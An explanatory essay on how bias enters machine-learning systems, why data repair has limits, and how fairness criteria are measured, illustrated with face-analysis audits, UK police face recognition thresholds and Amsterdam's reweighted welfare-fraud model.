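# Why data cannot be debiased: how bias enters machine-learning systems, and the turn to measuring outcomes

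## Where bias enters and how fairness is measured

In machine learning, a computer derives a program's rules from examples instead of a programmer writing them by hand. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to sort applications, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, opens with the case for using them. Its introduction cites a 2002 study of mortgage lending that found automated underwriting more accurate and less racially disparate than manual underwriting.

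Austria's public employment service scored job seekers on their prospects of finding work. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) recounts that women, older people and disabled people systematically got lower scores, which reduced their access to support programmes. Bias, in this sense, is a systematic and unjustified difference in how a system treats or serves groups of people. These are mostly protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as sex, race, age or disability, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Statisticians, by contrast, call an estimate biased if it misses the true value on average, whether or not anyone is wronged. A shop's delivery estimates are biased in this sense if they are always a few hours too early.

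Many engineers trace bias to the training data. In June 2020, a tool for sharpening blurry photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied on Twitter: "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He added that if the same system were trained on pictures from Senegal, everyone would look African. In the philosophical paper *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2025) treats both LeCun's remark about biased data and the remedy it implies, cleaning the data, as typical of AI researchers. Whether cleaning the data works depends on how people build these systems.

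### From a target to a decision

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, follow an imaginary loan-approval system from start to finish. The team first needs a target, the quantity that the system will predict. The bank cares about creditworthiness, which Barocas et al. point out is a concept lenders invented for their own purposes, not an intrinsic property of a person. Nobody can look it up, so the team uses something on record, such as whether a past borrower repaid. Targets often stand in for the real concern in this way. An employer who wants "good employees" may have only managers' review scores to go on, and those scores reflect the managers' prejudices.

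Next the team gathers data. It might choose residents of a certain state, credit card holders, or people who have applied for loans before, and each choice produces a different sample. For every person, the team records features (income, debts, occupation) and a label, the answer the model will learn to predict. A bank has repayment labels only for people it has lent money to.

Next, an algorithm trains the model by adjusting it to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. The team in the example uses 600 of its 1,000 records for training, 100 to compare versions of the model, and 300 to test the version it picks. The finished model gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, which the team can read as the estimated probability of default.

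A score is not yet an answer, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the bank refuses. The textbook's third chapter, *Classification*, shows that a threshold of one half produces the fewest errors overall. That is the right choice only if both kinds of error cost the same. If correct decisions cost nothing, the cheapest threshold is

cost of a wrong refusal ÷ (cost of a wrong refusal + cost of a missed default).

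A bank that loses nine times as much on a default as on turning away a good customer should refuse anyone whose risk of default exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. Two banks with the same data and model can rationally treat the same applicant differently if their losses differ.

Finally, people act on the result, and their actions change the data the next model learns from. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan illustrate this with a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who ran a published crime-prediction algorithm on police records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents for drug policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. In the simulation, the gap then grew, because police find crime where they patrol and add it to the records.

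### Seven sources of harm

In 1996, well before machine learning was common, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum drew up the classic division of bias in computer systems into three types. Pre-existing bias comes from society or the designers and exists before the system does. Technical bias comes from the design itself, for instance from a small screen that hides some options or a crude formalisation of a vague concept. Emergent bias appears in use, when users have different abilities or values than the designers expected.

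Stinson finds these categories too coarse for current disputes and gives the example of Street Bump, an app that Boston used to collect reports of potholes from drivers' smartphones. Wealthier districts had more smartphones, so more reports came from them. This bias could be called pre-existing because the inequality came first, technical because the design relied on certain phones, or emergent because the designers misjudged who would use the app, but the city could not work out from the label what to fix.

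Suresh and Guttag sort by stage instead, which makes their scheme more useful to anyone planning a repair. They list seven sources of harm.

| Source | Stage | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world before any data | Accurate data describe an unequal world, and the model reproduces it |
| Representation bias | Gathering data | Some people are scarce in the sample, and the model works worse for them |
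| Measurement bias | Choosing target, features and labels | The recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the real one, or a poorer one for some groups |
| Aggregation bias | Training | One model serves groups for whom the same signs mean different things |
| Learning bias | Training | The training objective or method widens gaps in performance |
| Evaluation bias | Testing | The test data or the chosen measure hide failures on some groups |
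| Deployment bias | Acting on the result | People use the system for something other than its purpose |

Some of these are easy to illustrate. About 45 percent of the photographs in ImageNet, a collection widely used to train image classifiers, came from the United States and 2.1 percent from India. Classifiers trained on it did markedly worse on Indian pictures of bridegrooms, for example. If a factory inspects one site more strictly than the others, it will record more mistakes there even if the quality of the work is the same. Experts from the community who read tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago found that some apparent threats were lines from a local rapper. A model built for all of Twitter would miss this. A court may use a score designed for pretrial release decisions to set the length of a sentence.

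The categories overlap, as Suresh and Guttag acknowledge, but two hypothetical cases show why they are useful. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and notices that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the gap shrinks. Her colleague trains a model to rate applicants for a laboratory job, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it underrates women. He also adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes. The medical data had included too few women, while the hiring data contained many ratings that undervalued women, so more ratings from the same source repeated the pattern.

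People reach a decision with a machine-learning system in several steps: they draw a sample, record features and labels to represent what they care about, fit a model, measure its quality, and combine its output with other considerations. Collecting more data changes only the sample. The new records are measured in the same way, so anyone who tries to repair a dataset by adding to it has assumed, usually without noticing, that the features and labels were sound. Changing the sample can still help more than critics of data work sometimes admit. A team can deliberately over-sample some cases so that the data stop mirroring an unjust state of affairs, and Suresh and Guttag allow that this may work against historical bias. They also note that a more balanced sample can reduce learning bias, because a flawed training method often performs badly on rare cases.

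### Four readings of "data cannot be debiased"

People who say data cannot be debiased may mean quite different things, and evidence for one meaning often does not support another.

People who say data cannot be debiased may mean that repair is impractical. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, made the best-known version of this argument in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021), which attacks the belief that a model merely reflects its dataset. She writes that the usual fixes, such as re-sampling the data or reweighting them (making some training examples count more than others), are costly. They also require the team to know in advance which traits are responsible for the bias, and to have complete labels for those traits and for all their proxies, the features that carry information about group membership without naming it.

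The demand about proxies is the harder one. *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which at the time of writing correlated slightly with being female in the United States. One such signal reveals almost nothing about a person, but a browsing history holds hundreds, and together they identify gender with high accuracy. If the team deletes the gender column, the model can still learn to infer gender from the remaining data. The trait labels are often missing too. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) points out that most of the field's fairness tools require data on the protected trait. Arriagada-Bruneau (2026), in *Bias in the Machine*, judges that practitioners rarely meet Hooker's conditions.

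These conditions are rarely met, but the heart-attack researcher met them easily because medical records state a patient's sex and she had a fair idea of what to look for. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) argues that data biases are key drivers of discrimination and remain understudied, which suggests that some of the difficulty comes from neglect. Hooker's argument is about cost and information, and costs can fall and information can improve.

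A more radical reading is that there is no neutral reference to correct towards, however good the records. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that the link between smoking and cancer is knowledge, while the idea that girls like pink is a stereotype, yet both are patterns in the data. A learning algorithm has no general way to tell them apart, because the difference lies in social norms and moral judgement. Even a perfectly representative sample of a prejudiced society, which is unbiased in the statistical sense, will contain that society's prejudices. *Five views on the foundations of data science* reports a related argument by the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, who objects that talk of "fixing" bias presupposes a single correct answer. In her view, leaving the data alone is as much a choice as altering them.

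This reading seems right about "good employee" but overstated about heart attacks. A patient either had one or did not, so a dataset that misses a larger share of heart attacks in women than in men contains definite errors. The argument is weaker when a label has a factually correct value.

Another reading of the claim that data cannot be debiased is that no single correction is safe for every use, even if every dataset can be repaired for some purpose. This reading concerns datasets that someone certifies as debiased and passes on to strangers. If a team strips all traces of sex from a set of personal records, the result may be better for screening job applicants but could do harm in diagnosis, since men and women with the same illness can show different symptoms. Suresh and Guttag warn that predictions made independently of group membership will probably not cure aggregation bias. Even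 in hiring, it is unclear whether removing such information helps. The textbook notes that the age at which people begin programming correlates with gender in the United States, but this age also reflects years of experience, which bear on whether someone can do the job. Removing it therefore removes both a proxy for gender and information about qualifications.

The remaining claim is that later stages add bias even to good data. Stinson's example does not involve machine learning. For online teaching in 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to virtual classrooms in alphabetical order, then could not hire teachers fast enough, so classes at the end of the alphabet started late. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two weeks. The list of names was accurate, and changing it would have meant changing the children's surnames.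 Stinson once supervised an exam hall where some 80 students had Z surnames, and nearly all of them were Asian. Alphabetical order did no harm there because every hall had the same desks and lighting. The harm to the school pupils came from using it to decide who got scarce teachers first.

The evidence from machine learning itself is harder to interpret. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) reports that ad hoc fixes, including changes to the data distribution, often have little practical effect and at worst widen the gap they were meant to close. It attributes this to a failure to consider the system as a whole. Arriagada-Bruneau describes a study by Degelin and colleagues of grant recommendations built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The bias against Black researchers persisted after the team balanced the data and removed explicit marks of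 identity, and balancing left Asian and Hispanic researchers with lower-valued recommendations. The bias may still have come from data, because BERT had already been trained on a large amount of text that nobody had balanced. Hooker's experiments with compressed models are a cleaner test because they hold the data fixed and vary only the method. Such a test can show that training matters, but not whether a neutral reference exists.

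### Three meanings of "outcome"

An alternative to inspecting the data is to inspect what the system does with people, and to judge it by its outcomes. That word hides an ambiguity. It can mean the prediction, such as a score of 0.3 for risk of default. It can mean the decision, the bank's yes or no, which depends on the threshold as well as the score. Or it can mean the effect on a person's life: the refused applicant finds another lender, or pays far more for credit, or gives up on the business. (Some authors also call the thing being predicted, here the default, an outcome. "Event" is the safer word for that.)

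In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) argue that most work on fairness measures predictions and assumes that fair outcomes will follow. A refusal may hurt a qualified applicant from a poor district more than one with savings and a helpful family, so equal treatment in scoring can still lead to unequal harm. They tested this on a standard set of German credit records. First they found the lending rules with the best balance between accuracy and equality of opportunity, which here means equal approval rates across groups among applicants who would repay. Then they measured the same rules by the lender's expected profit and the borrowers' welfare. The rules covered only a small and often inferior part of the possible combinations of profit and welfare.

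Profit also depended heavily on the definition of justice used. A lender with a separate threshold for each group could keep about 98 percent of its maximum profit when the aim was to do as well as possible by the worse-off group, but profit fell below 75 percent of the maximum when the aim was to eliminate the difference in welfare between groups. These are modelled effects, based on values the researchers assigned to each combination of decision and repayment. Credit records do not include what happened to people whom a bank turned away. This gap is the main reason most fairness measurement uses predictions and decisions, which are easy to count.

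### The fairness criteria

A fairness criterion is a numerical condition on a system's decisions or errors across groups. The common ones all start from the confusion matrix, a table that counts cases by what the system predicted and what happened. Suppose a bank has 100 borrowers in each of two groups. It flags some as likely to default but lends to all of them anyway, so it learns who defaults.

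| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and defaulted (true positives) | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but repaid (false positives) | 10 | 16 |
| Not flagged, but defaulted (false negatives) | 10 | 4 |
| Not flagged, and repaid (true negatives) | 40 | 64 |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted event occurs. Here it is 50 percent in group A (40 + 10 defaults) and 20 percent in group B (16 + 4).

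Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, holds if the system flags each group at the same rate, regardless of who defaulted. The bank's system fails this test because it flags 50 percent of group A and 32 percent of group B.

The equal error rates criterion, called equalized odds in the technical literature, requires both the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be the same across groups. The false positive rate, the share of people who were flagged among those who repaid, is 20 percent in both groups (10 of 50 in group A and 16 of 80 in group B). The false negative rate, the share of people who were not flagged among those who defaulted, is also 20 percent in both (10 of 50 and 4 of 20), so the bank meets the criterion.

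Predictive parity instead requires that, among the people the system flagged, the same share of each group was flagged correctly. That share is 40 of 50, or 80 percent, in group A and 16 of 32, or 50 percent, in group B. The bank fails this test because half the flagged borrowers in group B were good customers, compared with a fifth in group A.

Scores are calibrated if a given score corresponds to the same real frequency of the event in every group. Of the people scored at 0.3, for example, about three in ten should default whichever group they belong to. The bank's flag can be treated as a crude score with two values. "High" then corresponds to an 80 percent default rate in group A and 50 percent in group B, while "low" corresponds to 20 percent and about 6 percent. The flag is therefore not calibrated, and a loan officer who read it the same way for everyone would be misled.

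| Criterion | In symbols: equal across groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | P(flag) | 50% | 32% |
| Equal error rates | P(flag given repaid); P(no flag given default) | 20%; 20% | 20%; 20% |
| Predictive parity | P(default given flag) | 80% | 50% |
| Calibration | P(default given score), for "high" and "low" | 80%; 20% | 50%; 6% |

Each criterion addresses a different complaint. A borrower in group B who was flagged but would have repaid can object that half the flags in her group are wrong. The bank can reply that borrowers who would repay have the same 20 percent chance of being flagged in either group. Both statements are true of the same 200 people. The dispute over the COMPAS risk score drew public attention to the mathematical question of whether a system can meet all the criteria at once.

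A bank that is dissatisfied with its fairness figures can change them without altering the data or retraining the model, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each group. Adjusting a trained model's scores or decision thresholds in this way is called post-processing.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to computing one figure per group and comparing it with a fixed limit. In a subgroup with two defaulters, a single missed default moves the false negative rate from zero to 50 percent, and an auditor who splits the data by race, sex and age together will soon have many subgroups this small. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group and identify when there are too few cases to support a conclusion. He adds that groups can have equal final rates even when the model treats them differently, because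 it may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel out.

Measuring results doesn't entirely avoid the problems with data. An auditor still needs to know who belongs to which group, at least for the people in the test, so part of Hooker's second condition still applies. Every criterion except statistical parity also compares the system's output with recorded labels, which may themselves be biased. If supervisors underrate women, a hiring model that reproduces their ratings perfectly has a measured error rate of zero for both men and women, so it passes the test of equal error rates.

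## Face analysis: better data reduced the errors

Face analysis is a strong example for defenders of data repair because its labels are largely free of bias. Whether two pictures show the same person is a matter of fact, and people mostly agree whether a politician in an official portrait is a man or a woman. If a system makes more mistakes on some faces than on others, the likely causes are the choice of photographs and the training, and a company can change which photographs it uses.

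### A benchmark of parliamentarians

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that take a photograph of a face and return "male" or "female". Existing test collections were poorly suited to this. Only 4.4 percent of the people in IJB-A, which a US agency had released as an especially diverse set, were darker-skinned women, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and still score above 95 percent.

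Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and most of their people have skin tones near one end of the range or the other. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six Fitzpatrick types, a scale that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. They counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the collection.

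| Share misclassified, 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall accuracy was between 88 and 94 percent, but darker-skinned women accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the errors. An auditor who compared only lighter with darker faces would have missed how concentrated the errors were among darker-skinned women, since Face++ did as well on darker men as on lighter men.

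Poor photography could have explained the errors instead, because the portraits from the African parliaments tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analyzed the South African portraits separately, since these were as sharp as the European ones and showed both darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people. Microsoft's product classified every man and every lighter-skinned woman in this group correctly, but misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women.

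### The companies' second attempt

The three companies received the results in December 2017, two months before the public did. IBM released a new version after 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about 190. Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the new versions in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
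|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

As the products improved, the error rate for lighter-skinned men stayed the same or fell slightly at all three companies. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that the original audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos, which misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 percent of darker-skinned women, respectively. These high error rates make it less likely that the whole industry was simply getting better, although nobody had measured those two products a year earlier.

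IBM credited its data, saying that "AI systems are only as effective as the data they're trained on." Microsoft and Kairos published similar statements. The companies did not disclose exactly what was in their new training sets or what else they had changed, so the re-test is good evidence that they could close the gap quickly but weaker evidence of how they did it. They may also have tuned their products to this kind of portrait, since the 2018 paper described the benchmark in enough detail for anyone to rebuild it. IBM rebuilt a version and reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, but it counted only answers with confidence scores above 99 percent. Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 17.0 percent for the same group.

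### Why more examples help

A common approximation for the error of a model that has seen n examples of a group is

error(n) ≈ a · n^(−b) + c.

The first term shrinks as examples accumulate, but more data of the same kind cannot bring the error below c. Suppose a = 3, b = 0.5 and c = 0.01 for two groups of faces, and the training set holds 10,000 faces from one group and 100 from the other. The error is 4 percent for the common group and 31 percent for the scarce one. If the company collects another 9,900 faces from the scarce group, the gap disappears. If it collects them from the common group instead, that group's error falls by less than one percentage point.

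This is representation bias, which more data can reduce. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) cites an argument by Chen and colleagues that a team should collect more data, rather than constrain the model, when unfairness comes from small samples. More data can close the gap fully only if both groups have the same error floor, c. If one group's labels are wrong more often, or its pictures carry less of the relevant information, its c is higher and part of the gap will remain.

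Training on equal numbers of women and men doesn't guarantee equal accuracy either. The same paper describes a Pew Research Center test in which every model was trained on such data but was still somewhat better at recognising one group than the other. A team can balance its data on the trait it has recorded while the model relies on other traits that remain unbalanced.

Skin colour itself may not cause the errors. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) tested this on a close copy of the parliamentary benchmark. According to *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020), it found that skin type had a minimal effect on the classifier's answers. Buolamwini and Gebru had already suggested that darker skin might be correlated with facial shapes or styles of presenting one's gender that were rare in the training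 data. If so, a company would achieve little by darkening the photographs it already has, and would need photographs of different people.

The labels are also open to dispute, because all three products classified faces only as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that this does not address transgender identities. More photographs will not help people whom neither label fits.

### LeCun, Gebru and PULSE

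PULSE, the Duke University tool that turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man in June 2020, searches the faces that an image generator can produce until it finds one that matches the blurred picture when shrunk to the same size. The result is a generated face rather than a sharpened photograph, and many different faces will match. The generator was trained on a collection of Flickr photographs in which most people were white, and Yann LeCun blamed that collection, much as IBM had blamed its own data.

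Gebru replied on Twitter that she was tired of this framing, and that "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She already knew about the problem of unbalanced photographs, having co-written *Gender Shades*. She complained that researchers kept returning to the dataset and ignored years of scholarship on who builds these systems, whom they are used on, and whether a given system should exist. LeCun answered that he had been explaining one system and had never said that data were the only cause. He listed other causes, including the features, the model's design, the training objective and how people deploy the model.

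I think LeCun is mostly right about PULSE, but his own example complicates his point. A generator trained only on Senegalese faces would fail white people in the same way, so replacing one narrow collection with another only changes who is affected by the errors. The collection also wasn't the only cause. The artist Mario Klingemann reported that he got more varied faces just by starting the search from different random points.

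Better data would not answer Gebru's broader objection. PULSE would invent a plausible face even if its generator were perfectly varied. A detective who gave it a blurred image of a suspect would get a sharp image of a person who may not exist.

### Police searches and the match threshold

Classifying gender is a minor use of face analysis. Recognition, which compares one face with others to establish identity, matters far more, and its error gaps between groups have persisted. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well 189 algorithms could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false positives were 10 to 100 times as frequent for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. A vendor's blog post, CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), gives a newer figure second-hand, citing research covered by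 the Federation of American Scientists. In that research, the system that performed best as of March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. This ratio compares two very specific groups and doesn't show how often either is misidentified.

Police in Britain submit a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera, to software that compares it with about 19 million custody photographs and returns those whose similarity score exceeds a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the government-commissioned test of this software, in which 401 volunteers supplied the search pictures and the database held about 180,000 images. When the volunteer was in the database and the testers set no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in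 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

The trouble came when the volunteer was *not* in the database, so that any match was false.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match: White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
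| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Every row uses the same data and model. At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman was about 100 times as likely to produce a false match as one for a white woman (9.9 against 0.1 percent). At 0.70 it was less than five times as likely, but both rates were much higher, at 71.6 and 14.9 percent. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found the right person in 98 percent of searches for Asian volunteers, 91 percent for white volunteers and 87 percent for Black volunteers. These figures come from good photographs of a small number of people, including only 60 Black women, so they are a rough guide to searches with grainy footage.

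Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had already learned of the bias in September 2024 and greatly reduced it by ordering a higher match threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month. The drop in possible matches includes wrong ones as well as right ones, so it doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost.

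The authorities refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold now applies. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that at the police's setting, the system finds the right person over 99 percent of the time. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the disparities are clear. The Home Office relies on trained staff to check every match, and says it has bought a replacement algorithm that can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. If the replacement performs as promised, it will be another case in which a technical fix worked. But in November 2026, the police inspectorate found that the algorithm wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). Some investigators also did not know that a match was only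 a lead.

### Whose faces, and for what

People may want to avoid being seen by face-analysis systems at all, and also to avoid being mistaken for someone else, but developers reduce the mistakes by collecting more faces. Alice Xiang describes this conflict in *Being "Seen" vs. "Mis-Seen"* (2022). The burden of collection falls most heavily on groups that are scarce in existing datasets. After *Gender Shades*, IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr under open licences. Those users had no way to consent to the use of their photographs in face recognition.

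The British test shows the practical limits of relying on consent. The 401 volunteers, from acting agencies and the police cadets, gave informed consent. But the testers also needed a large database with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people, and they filled it with police custody photographs of about 116,000 others.

Being in such a database carries its own risk, because a false match implicates someone whose photograph is on file. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that police arrested a man named Choudhury for a crime 100 miles away, although he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day. They had his photograph only because of an earlier wrongful arrest in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out, and they now have a second photograph of him.

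Accuracy also does not affect whom the police decide to look for. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) reports, from police figures, that ethnic minority people made up 24 percent of those whom South Wales officers chose to scan with a smartphone in 2025, compared with 7 percent of the local population and 11 percent of arrests. The National Physical Laboratory calculated how such choices affect who is falsely matched. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37 percent of the top-ranked false matches and white men 4 percent. When the laboratory weighted the searches to reflect arrests, Black women made up 9 percent and white men 29 percent.

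Some of the companies that had improved their products came to doubt whether they should sell them. In June 2020, during the protests over racial justice in the United States, IBM left the face recognition business, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until Congress passed a law governing it. The British government now plans such a law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for police who use face recognition, and an independent body to enforce them.

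## Amsterdam's welfare checks: reweighting the training data

More photographs helped the face-analysis companies partly because the label on a photograph is usually a matter of fact. In 2019 the City of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. Its training labels were instead past judgements by the city's own staff. When a test showed that the model was biased, the city kept the records and labels but changed how much each record counted in training.

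Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts how the national government used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents claiming childcare benefits. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had also once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

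Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained Smart Check's code and test results, describes the city's aims for the system in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. More than half of its investigations into applications found nothing wrong, although investigators could demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes.

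Until then, a caseworker had read each application and passed on the suspicious ones. Smart Check was to take over this first screening. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", using 15 features such as earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. They chose a type of model that makes it fairly easy to see how each feature affects the score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department, where one employee decided whether it needed investigating and another carried out any investigation. A third employee made the final decision on the benefit.

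Leaving protected traits out of the data often does little to reduce bias. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained a model on Dutch census records to predict who had a high-level occupation. The gap between its predictions for men and women was 35 percentage points when the data included sex and still 18 points when it did not. On a set of American income records, removing the sex column made no real difference. Amsterdam's designers knew that their 15 features might indirectly reveal protected traits, so they tested the model on each group separately.

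### The same model under four criteria

Lighthouse Reports published four measures of the first model's performance for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. Scaled to 1,000 people in each group, they imply these counts:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating | 354 | 209 |
| Flagged, but not worth investigating | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating | 243 | 261 |
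| Not flagged, and not worth investigating | 226 | 393 |

Whether the model was unfair, and to whom, depends on which of these numbers one divides by which.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged (statistical parity) | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that were wrong (predictive parity) | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
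| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged (the city's criterion) | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |

Non-Dutch applicants had a valid complaint about the false positive rate, and Dutch applicants had one about the share of wrong flags. As with the bank's two groups of borrowers, both complaints were valid because the base rates differed. In these data, about 60 percent of the non-Dutch cases and 47 percent of the Dutch ones were labelled "investigation-worthy". Different base rates also lie behind the conflict between criteria in the COMPAS dispute. The labels came from staff judgements, so they don't show that non-Dutch residents make more mistakes.

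The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it thought the share of flags that were wrong had more to do with efficiency than with the effect on vulnerable groups.

This criterion is one of the end points of a decision tree in *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), a guide for people who build the city's models. Designers follow the tree by answering questions, including whether the intervention punishes or helps people, which people they are most concerned about, and "Do you trust the labels?" If they don't trust the labels, the handbook advises them not to compare error rates at all and to use an approach based on cause and effect instead. Amsterdam admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, so a confident yes to that question would have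 been hard to defend.

The criterion has a practical advantage, which is that an auditor needs to know only the size of each group and which of the flags were wrong. Nobody has to investigate the people whom the model passed over. But it also has a drawback that is easy to miss:

share of the group wrongly flagged = false positive rate × (1 − base rate).

A group with a high base rate has fewer members whom the model *could* flag wrongly, so each of them can face a higher risk before the group's total looks bad. Suppose the city had fully met its criterion by bringing the non-Dutch figure down to 13.70 percent, the same as the Dutch one. At the base rates above, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would still have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for a Dutch applicant.

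It is also unclear how these measures relate to the law. TU Eindhoven's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) finds that lawyers and data scientists often cannot tell where numerical methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination, despite several Dutch guides, including Amsterdam's handbook.

### How reweighting works

In the standard version of reweighting, which Kamiran and Calders developed, each training example gets the weight

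P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group, label).

The top of the fraction is the share of the data that this combination of group and label would make up if group and label were unrelated. The bottom is the share it actually makes up. Combinations that are rarer than expected therefore get a weight above 1, and more common ones get a weight below 1.

Kamiran and Calders illustrate this with ten job applicants, five men and five women. The employer hired four men and two women. Half the applicants are women and 60 percent of all applicants were hired, so if sex made no difference, hired women would make up 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent, of the applicants. They actually make up 20 percent, so each hired woman gets a weight of 0.3/0.2, or 1.5.

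| | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, hired | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, hired | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the weighted data, three out of five women and three out of five men got the job. During training, a mistake on the one rejected man counts as much as mistakes on two ordinary examples. The method doesn't change any labels, and the team needs to know people's sex only to calculate the weights, so the finished model can run without that information.

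In welfare checks the label is unfavorable to the applicant, so reweighting lowers the weight of positive cases from the disadvantaged group instead of raising it. If the two groups are of equal size and the base rates are 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent for Dutch applicants, the formula gives investigation-worthy cases a weight of 0.89 if the applicant is non-Dutch and 1.13 if Dutch. Cases not worth investigating get weights of 1.16 if the applicant is non-Dutch and 0.88 if Dutch. Non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order therefore count for more in training.

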